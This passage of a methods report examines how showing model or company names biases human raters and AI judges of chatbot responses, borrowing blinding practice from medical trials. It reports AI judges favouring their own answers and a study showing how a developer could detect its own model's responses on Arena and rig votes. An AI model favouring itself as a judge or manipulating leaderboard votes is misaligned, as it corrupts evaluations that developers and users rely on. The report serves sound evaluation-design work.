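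An estimate close to zero can still leave room for a meaningful effect if there are too few judgements. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that inconclusive comparisons of models often reflect too few judgements rather than equal quality. With 1,560 independent judgements per condition and an estimate of exactly zero, the 95% interval for δ would run from about −0.14 to 0.14. That excludes a shift of 0.2 but not one of 0.1, which would still lower a rival's score in a ranking by 17 points.

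### Did the raters read the names?

Raters who never look at the names will produce a δ of zero whatever they feel about the companies, so the researchers should ask each rater, after the last pair, which companies' models they saw. When Nahar and colleagues checked this, 415 of their 505 participants correctly identified their source label, and the results for trust were the same among those 415 as in the whole sample.

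The main analysis should still include all raters, even those who forgot the model's name. Famous names are easier to remember than obscure ones, so dropping the raters who forgot would remove different kinds of rater from different conditions. A second analysis of only those who remembered is also useful, and a large gap between the two results would suggest that many raters ignored the screen showing the name.

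The names also have to be believable. The researchers should remove any response that identifies its maker, and keep the position and wording of the label constant. Chae and colleagues did this with AI judges by changing only the phrase at the start of the prompt.

### Which raters, and which questions?

Employees, contractors who know the client and contractors who don't may react differently, so the laboratory should estimate δ for each group. It should also define "rival" from the rater's point of view. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans the same small falls in unemployment and inflation but mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. People rated the figures 5 to 10 points lower out of 100 when the question mentioned the party they opposed. Comparing the two versions without knowing each person's party would have hidden part of this effect. Similarly,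 the laboratory needs to know which companies each rater works for, has worked for or dislikes. A survey weeks before the test could collect this without revealing the test's purpose.

It is also important to divide the prompts by how easily a rater can check the response. Before the test, someone who will not see the results could sort the prompts into those with a checkable answer, such as code that runs or fails, and those that depend on judgement or on facts that are hard to look up. If raters use names mainly to fill gaps in their knowledge, δ should be near zero for the checkable prompts and larger for the rest. A similar δ in both groups would suggest a dislike that has little to do with doubts about accuracy.

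Detecting a difference in the effect between two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many judgements as detecting the average effect, if the difference is as large as that average. Testing more groups also makes false positives more likely. Three contrasts between names, three groups of raters and two kinds of prompt make 18 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one result would still be "significant" 60% of the time. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can correct for multiple tests and for repeated judgements.

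A correction for multiple tests works only if the researchers report how many tests they ran. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) note in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that machine-learning researchers seldom state their questions before they collect data. The laboratory should file a dated plan with an outside registry, naming the main contrast, the sample size, the exclusions and the groups. It has a commercial interest in the answer, since a large δ would cast doubt on its published comparisons.

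### Will raters guess the purpose?

Raters who see company names above every response may realise that somebody is testing their loyalty. Some might then favour a rival's model to look fair, and others might favour their employer's model because they think their employer wants that.

Evidence from online surveys is reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average this did not change the results, even when the researchers also paid people to confirm the hypothesis. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed later work and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

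The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) raises the less comforting possibility that survey participants don't react to hints because they barely read them. Working raters read more carefully and depend on the laboratory for their income, so they may respond more to what it seems to want.

Mummolo and Peterson describe how to make a study's purpose less obvious by varying several details at once. For example, the screen could show the model's name beside the response's word count and the date it was written. If doubts remain, the researchers can measure how much guessing the purpose affects raters' choices. They would tell one extra group that the researchers expect the home model to win, and another that the researchers expect the rival to win. If these explicit statements barely change the choices, a rater's private guess is unlikely to have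 changed them much.

### Telling raters something false

Putting the rival's name on the home model's response deceives the workers who rate it. Kaushik and colleagues argue that crowdworkers are clearly human subjects when researchers randomly assign them to conditions to study how they work, as happens here. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on human subjects, but it binds only institutions that accept federal money or have agreed to follow it. A private laboratory may have no legal duty to consult an ethics board, but it would still be wise to do so.

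The rule has a simplified route for harmless behavioural studies. According to the text published by the Social Security Administration, a study that deceives people about its nature or purpose can use this route only if they agree beforehand that they will be unaware of it or misled about it. A laboratory could tell raters weeks ahead that a few future tasks may contain inaccurate background information, and ask them to agree. Raters must be able to refuse without penalty, which is harder to guarantee when the person asking also assigns their work.

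Afterwards the researchers should tell each rater which names were false and why, and let them withdraw their answers. Telling them also corrects any bad impression of a real company that a false label created. The laboratory should not use these judgements to assess raters' performance or to train the reward model.

Raters who learn in a debriefing that some names were false may doubt the next thing the laboratory tells them. Experimental economists mostly avoid deception for this reason. Many of them distinguish withholding information from giving false information, although *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban* argues that the case against lying to participants may also apply to misleading omissions.

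A laboratory that won't use false names can compare true names with no names on the same pairs. This still estimates δ, but it needs about 3,120 judgements in total instead of 780, before any allowance for repeated raters. The extra judgements would take about 1,170 hours at half an hour each, the upper limit for the Gemini contractors. This design also can't test whether a name has the same effect whatever text it is attached to. It is probably still the better choice for a company that mainly wants to know whether its current screen biases its labels.

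### What old data can show

Some laboratories may already have labels from raters who saw the model names and from raters who didn't. Comparing the two sets takes little effort and involves no deception, but the sets usually differ in other ways too.

The named votes from Arena's Side by Side mode show how this can mislead. Suppose that in blind votes a model wins 60% of its battles on coding and 40% on essays, with equal numbers of each, so it wins 50% overall. If people who know its reputation pick it mostly for coding, so that coding makes up 80% of its named votes, it will win 56% of those votes. That would look like a source shift of 0.24, even though seeing the names changed no votes. Matching the votes by subject would correct the error in this example, but other differences between the voters would remain.

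Arena's users can also vote after the names appear, which allows a comparison of the same person's votes on the same conversation with and without the names. But by then they have already made a blind choice and may want to stick to it.

A laboratory that once showed model names and later hid them can use its existing records to compare the same raters' labels before and after the change, though new models or guidelines may have arrived around the same time. It could also take old pairs that raters judged with names and give them to new raters without names. The texts are then identical, but the new raters may differ from the old ones. Old data come closest to an experiment when chance determined which raters saw the names, for example because a software update reached raters in random order.

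## What would it take to remove the effect?

A laboratory can easily take model names off the rating screen, and a few further steps remove most of the other direct clues. Writing style is harder to remove because doing so changes the response being judged. Blinding will therefore usually reduce the source shift but not eliminate it, and asking raters one extra question gives a rough idea of how much remains.

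### A protocol, clue by clue

The rating software should assign new neutral names and random positions for every pair. Otherwise, raters could come to treat a letter such as "A" as a brand, and a habit of favouring the left-hand response could help one company. The software should also clear file names and document properties, and show both responses only when both are complete, because models write at different speeds and a regular user may know which one is slow.

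Both responses need the same font, spacing and treatment of lists and headings, so that the formatting doesn't reveal which model wrote them. Drug trials have a similar problem when a medicine has a recognisable taste. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, gives the example of masking the taste with an added flavour. It also asks researchers who call a trial blind to explain how they blinded it, which would be a good rule for anyone who publishes a ranking of models.

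Next, before raters see a pair of responses, a program should check each response for statements that identify its maker and replace the pair if it finds any. A language model can do this more reliably than a search for company names, which would flag a reply about Google's share price even though it doesn't reveal who wrote it, and would miss a reply that names no company but describes its own app's menus, which may reveal its maker. If 2% of responses identify their maker, the laboratory has to replace about 4% of pairs.

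Instructions and pay can undo all of this, as on the Bard project, where workers knew they had to beat GPT-4. Guidelines should describe a good answer without mentioning a competitor, and bonuses should reward careful work, such as catching planted errors, whichever response wins. An outside firm can recruit raters without telling them who the client is, which removes loyalty to the client but not the raters' own likes and dislikes. Employees know who employs them, so they shouldn't judge pairs that include a competitor when the result matters.

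People who know which model wrote each response should not rate, settle disagreements or choose which labels to discard. Settling disagreements is especially risky because raters disagree most about evenly matched pairs, where a slight preference for one company can decide the result. The plan for an epilepsy trial, *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))*, describes one way to do this. The researchers keep patients' results and course attendance in separate databases, so nobody entering results can see who took the course. If a researcher learns a patient's group at one visit, someone else does the next assessment. The trial's statistician doesn't know the groups either. A laboratory could keep the record of which model wrote each response locked until its analysts have decided which labels to exclude and how to do the main calculation.

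### What knowing the source does to medical judgements

The best evidence on how much such precautions matter comes from medicine, where blinding has been standard practice since about 1950. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others did not. Both kinds of assessor judged the same outcome, usually in the same patients. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

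The assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received recorded 35% fewer failures among patients who had the new treatment and 18% fewer among the rest. Equal leniency towards both groups would have cancelled out, as a general penalty on AI writing would, but the extra leniency towards the new treatment exaggerated its benefit.

Researchers measure this with the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the control. Dividing the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors' gives 1 if knowing the treatment made no difference, and less than 1 if it made the new treatment look better. The natural logarithm of this ratio, with the sign reversed, is on the same scale as δ. It is what the label "new treatment" adds to a judgement minus what the label "control" adds, just as δ is what the home company's label adds minus what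 the rival's adds.

| Review and comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, same trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.45 |
| Pitre and colleagues, same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | 0.15 |
| Pitre and colleagues, mostly different trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | 0.20 |
| Moustgaard and colleagues, different trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | −0.01 |

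The middle rows come from *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), which pooled earlier reviews. For outcomes measured on a scale, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations, or roughly 0.4 in log-odds.

The last row is the main evidence against a large effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments and found no average difference, even for subjective outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues concluded that blinding may matter less than doctors believe, or that their method may have missed its effect, and they advised researchers to keep blinding trials. Trials that blind their assessors can differ from other trials in many ways, so Hróbjartsson,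 in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, considers it more reliable to compare blinded and unblinded assessors within one trial. Those comparisons do show a bias, though its size is uncertain.

These results apply only partly to preference labels. Like raters, the assessors made subjective judgements and may have hoped for a particular result. But the assessors were comparing a new treatment with an old one, so their bias probably came from hope for the new treatment rather than hostility to a competitor. Contractors who don't care which company wins should show less bias. Employees may be more like the assessors, although Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear link between the bias and how involved the assessor was in the trial.

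In the trials with available data, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the assessments of about 3% of patients would typically have removed the bias. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. A laboratory whose quality control checks only whether raters agree could easily miss a shift of this size caused by telling them which model wrote a response.

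### Asking raters to guess

The laboratory can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess which model wrote a response. After a rater's last pair, the software selects one of the two responses, and the rater chooses which of two named companies' models wrote it or answers "don't know". Asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues in the remaining pairs.

Bang's blinding index, which medical researchers use for such guesses, is

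index = (right − wrong) / all answers

The index runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. Suppose 100 raters see a response by the rival's model, and 60 guess right, 25 guess wrong and 15 say they don't know. The index is 0.35, with a 95% interval from about 0.18 to 0.52. Researchers sometimes treat anything below 0.2 or 0.3 as successful blinding. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, call these cut-offs ad hoc and recommend looking at the interval instead.

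In one of their examples, cardiologists reviewed initial readings of medical scans and guessed whether an AI or a sonographer, the technician who takes ultrasound images, had produced each one. For the AI's readings, they guessed right 557 times, guessed wrong 427 times and answered "don't know" 756 times, which gives an index of only 0.07. A scan reading leaves far less room for style than a chat reply does.

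The laboratory should calculate the index separately for each company's responses, because raters may guess one name more often. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also discuss, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives the maximum index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had a sham treatment also guessed that it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. The average of the two indexes is about 0.10, which reflects that patients could hardly tell the treatments apart.

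The average is useful for another reason. Suppose that for the home model's responses, 45 of 100 raters guess right, 40 guess wrong and 15 don't know, an index of 0.05. The average for the two companies is then 0.20. If a guess affects a rater as much as a printed name would, a response gains h when the rater attributes it to the home company and v when the rater attributes it to the rival. The home model's average advantage is

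(0.45h + 0.40v) − (0.25h + 0.60v) = 0.20(h − v) = 0.20δ

The average index is the share of the source shift that remains after blinding, as long as raters answer "don't know" equally often for both companies. If δ is 0.4, the rival would lose about 14 Elo points with blinding, compared with 69 if every rater saw the names.

The wording of the question can change the index a great deal. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) describes a heart trial in which 29% of patients at one hospital answered "don't know", compared with 72% at another. If half the raters who guessed in the example above had said "don't know" instead, the rival's index would have fallen from 0.35 to about 0.18 without anyone becoming worse at recognising models. Petroff and colleagues recommend leaving that option out. It is also best to offer only two company names,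 because with five, random guesses would be right 20% of the time and give an index of −0.6.

### When a right guess reflects quality

Raters may correctly guess which model wrote each response because one response was better, not because they recognised its style. The statistician Senn (2004) argues in *Turning a blind eye* that a successful drug trial should similarly show "unblinding through efficacy", since patients who recover will suspect that they had the real drug.

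People make this inference even when it is wrong. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) surveyed women in two trials of a procedure intended to help them conceive by disturbing the lining of the womb. The trials found no evidence that it worked. Yet among the women who guessed at the end of the study which procedure they had received, all nine who had the real one and became pregnant thought it was real. So did five of the eight who became pregnant after a sham procedure, compared with 15 of the 62 who didn't become pregnant after the sham.

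Raters who guess that the home company's model wrote whichever response they preferred could also push the index above zero. If the home model wins 60% of the pairs, their guesses will be right 60% of the time, and the index will be 0.2 even if no rater recognizes the model.

Splitting the guesses by whether the home response won can reveal raters who assume that the response they preferred is the home one. These raters are always right when the home response won and always wrong when it lost, so the indices for the two groups are 1 and −1, which average to zero. Raters who recognise style will usually be right in both groups. The laboratory can also ask raters to explain their guesses, as Lensen and colleagues did. "It uses a lot of dashes" suggests that the rater recognised the style, while "it was the better answer" suggests that the rater guessed from quality. The laboratory can also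 have separate people guess the sources without judging quality.

Even if raters really can recognize which model wrote a response, that doesn't prove their labels are biased. According to Lensen and colleagues, the CONSORT guidelines dropped their advice to report such tests because what matters is whether people act on their beliefs. The index is therefore most informative alongside a measurement of δ from an experiment that shows raters model names.

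### Can a laboratory hide style?

A language model could rewrite both responses in a common style before raters see them, but this only partly hides the source from software. Paraphrasing did little to reduce the accuracy of the classifier trained by Sun and colleagues. Given only a one-paragraph summary of each response, the classifier still identified the right chatbot out of five 58.1% of the time. Raters who recognise a model by visible habits, such as a frequent opening phrase, would probably lose more accuracy than the classifier did, but nobody seems to have tested this.

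The larger problem is that rewriting changes what raters are judging. A neutral rewrite would turn both the warm and the blunt reply to the nervous speaker into advice to practise and get some sleep, removing the difference that most raters cared about. The rewriting model might also repair a clumsy explanation or drop a caveat. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), researchers had language models rewrite people's texts, then used classifiers to predict the writers' traits. After rewriting, the writers' predicted age rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, and their predicted moral concerns were stronger.

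Labels on rewritten text are also awkward to train on. If the laboratory attaches them to the original responses, it trains the reward model on text the raters never read. If it attaches them to the rewritten versions, the reward model learns from text unlike what the company's model writes. Rewriting is therefore more useful as a check on a sample of pairs, especially when raters are judging factual accuracy. A change in the win rate would mean that style had mattered, but it would still be unclear whether raters disliked the style itself or the company they associated with it.

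Removing only the formatting is a milder step, but it helps less. After Sun and colleagues removed formatting and punctuation, their classifier still identified the model 95.1% of the time. When they instead replaced all the words with placeholders and kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, it was right 73.1% of the time. Plain text removes clues that a person can spot at a glance, but it also removes headings and lists that may help the user.

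Statistical adjustment leaves the responses as they are and corrects the scores afterwards. Arena notes that the Bradley–Terry model is easy to extend for this purpose. With length as the only feature, the equation is

log-odds of choosing A over B = s_A − s_B + β × (length of A − length of B)

Suppose a rival's responses average 400 words and the home model's average 300. Raters favour the longer response by 0.2 in log-odds per 100 words, and the rival leads by 0.3. Adjusting for length cuts that lead to 0.1.

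Adjusting for length makes the lead fairer if the extra words are padding, but it takes away credit that the rival earned if those words include a warning the user needed. The equation also assumes that length has the same effect on every kind of prompt, though a user who asks for a poem and one who asks for a phone number want different things.

Adjustment can correct only for measured features. If raters recognise GPT by its aphorisms and mark it down, a correction for length, headings and lists will leave most of that penalty in place. This correction does even less when raters can see the models' names, because they can then penalise the rival's responses whatever their style. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that no analysis can reliably correct for this kind of bias once it is in the data.

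Changing what raters see on the screen will not stop someone who is determined to identify a model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, wrote a program that a developer could use to recognise its own model's responses on Arena from the probability the model would give each word. It detected 91% to 100% of the responses from three test models. In a simulation with 55,000 Arena votes, turning 10% of them into votes for the developer's model raised each of the three by at least four places. Unlike a laboratory, a public site cannot choose its raters, so it has to detect such voters from their behaviour.

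### Rubrics, warnings and discarded pairs

Some laboratories may prefer to use a rubric, which lists the qualities raters should judge, because it requires less reorganisation. A rubric gives raters less freedom to follow a general impression of a company. It works best for qualities they can check, such as whether code runs, but leaves a lot to their judgement on open questions. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, with unlimited time and five named criteria. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

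Labels can also affect ratings on criteria that sound objective. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, they changed even the ratings of logical accuracy. Nobody appears to have tested whether a rubric reduces the effect of a company's name.

Warning raters about bias is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. Raters can't tell how far to correct themselves, as in Ross's account of forewarning. A warning about rival companies may also remind raters of a competition they hadn't been thinking about.

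Discarding pairs in which a response named its maker removes the most obviously affected labels. But the rater has already spent time on the pair and still remembers how that model writes. The discarded pairs also aren't a random sample. Models mostly identify themselves when users ask about them, so the final data will contain few such questions. Screening out these pairs before raters see them also leaves few such questions in the data, but it avoids the other two problems.

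These remedies are worth adding to blinding, and a rubric may improve the labels for other reasons. But none of them is a good substitute for blinding, because hiding the model's name is easier than persuading raters to ignore it.

### AI judges need a different panel

Hiding model names from an AI judge removes only the effect of the names. This is still worth doing, because all the judges in the blog-post experiment favoured Claude's name, and adding more judges would not have corrected a preference they shared. The prompt also shouldn't tell the judge which model it is. But the judge's preference for its own responses remains after both steps.

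A panel of judges from several companies reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other seven judges did. When all eight rankings are averaged, its own vote raises its answers by 2.94 / 8, or 0.37 places. The smaller Qwen model's self-preference of 0.32 raises its answers by only 0.04 places. The panel would therefore give GPT-5.6 Sol an advantage of about a third of a place over the Qwen model.

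Leaving out any judge that wrote one of the answers removes this advantage. Leaving out every model from the two companies is safer, since models from one developer may share preferences. Some models have also been trained on another company's outputs, and a judge may favour a model that learned its style. A panel with no connection to either response may be hard to assemble, and its members could still prefer the same kind of writing. Comparing their labels with blind human labels on a sample of the same pairs would help detect that. This arrangement is inferred from how self-preference works, and no one seems to have tested how well it protects a comparison between companies.

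### When names should stay on the screen

Blinding is the wrong choice if a company wants to know how satisfied customers will be with a product they know by name. Customers see the brand whenever they use the product, and it may affect how much they trust an answer or how readily they forgive a mistake. The users who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o wanted that particular model, and a blind comparison of its replies would have missed part of what they valued.

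Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give the example of renowned soloists who tried new and old violins and guessed which were old with accuracy close to chance. A soloist who wants the best sound should therefore choose blind, but a concert hall that sells tickets to hear a famous old violin has good reason to care about the name. Medical researchers similarly distinguish trials that isolate a drug's effect from "pragmatic" trials, which test how a treatment works in ordinary use, where patients know what they are taking.

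Such a study should use actual or likely customers, not contractors, and show the names the way the product does. Even then, people's ratings may not predict what they do, as Abel and Johnson found with their short story, so renewals and repeat use may be better measures.

A company can also randomly assign customers to compare responses with or without the model names, and treat the difference in their preferences as the value of the brand. It should keep the named results out of reward model training, because the reward model would learn to reward or penalize the writing style associated with the brand.

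### A minimum protocol and a stricter one

Most laboratories could adopt the minimum protocol below with changes to their software and instructions.

| Part of the process | Minimum | Stricter version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Random neutral names and positions, one display format, both responses shown together | A sample of pairs judged again after rewriting |
| Responses that name their maker | Replaced before display | A person checks a sample for missed clues |
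| Raters | Instructions and pay that mention no competitor | An outside firm that doesn't name the client, and no employees |
| People who know the sources | Don't rate or settle disagreements | Don't choose exclusions or run the main analysis |
| Check on blinding | One guess per rater, after the last pair | Separate people who only guess sources |
| AI judges | No names or assigned identity | No judge from either company, plus some human labels |

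Suppose 200 raters make 50 judgements each and every judgement takes ten minutes, for a total of about 1,670 hours. The minimum version asks each rater a one-minute question at the end, which adds just over three hours in total. With 100 answers for each company, the average index of 0.20 in the earlier example would have a margin of error of about 0.12, which is small enough to detect a serious failure. The laboratory also has to generate replacements for the pairs it screens out.

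In the stricter version, judging 1,000 of the pairs again after rewriting them takes another 167 hours. Collecting 1,000 guesses from separate people, at two minutes each, takes 33 hours. Together these add about 12% to the rating time, not counting the outside firm's fee or the extra staff. Raters who don't know the client are also harder to train on what that client's users want.

A company that trains its reward model mainly on pairs from its own models would gain little from the stricter version, because a rival's name can't affect those pairs directly. The stricter version makes most sense for a company that publishes comparisons with its competitors, or whose raters recognise the models in the minimum version's test.
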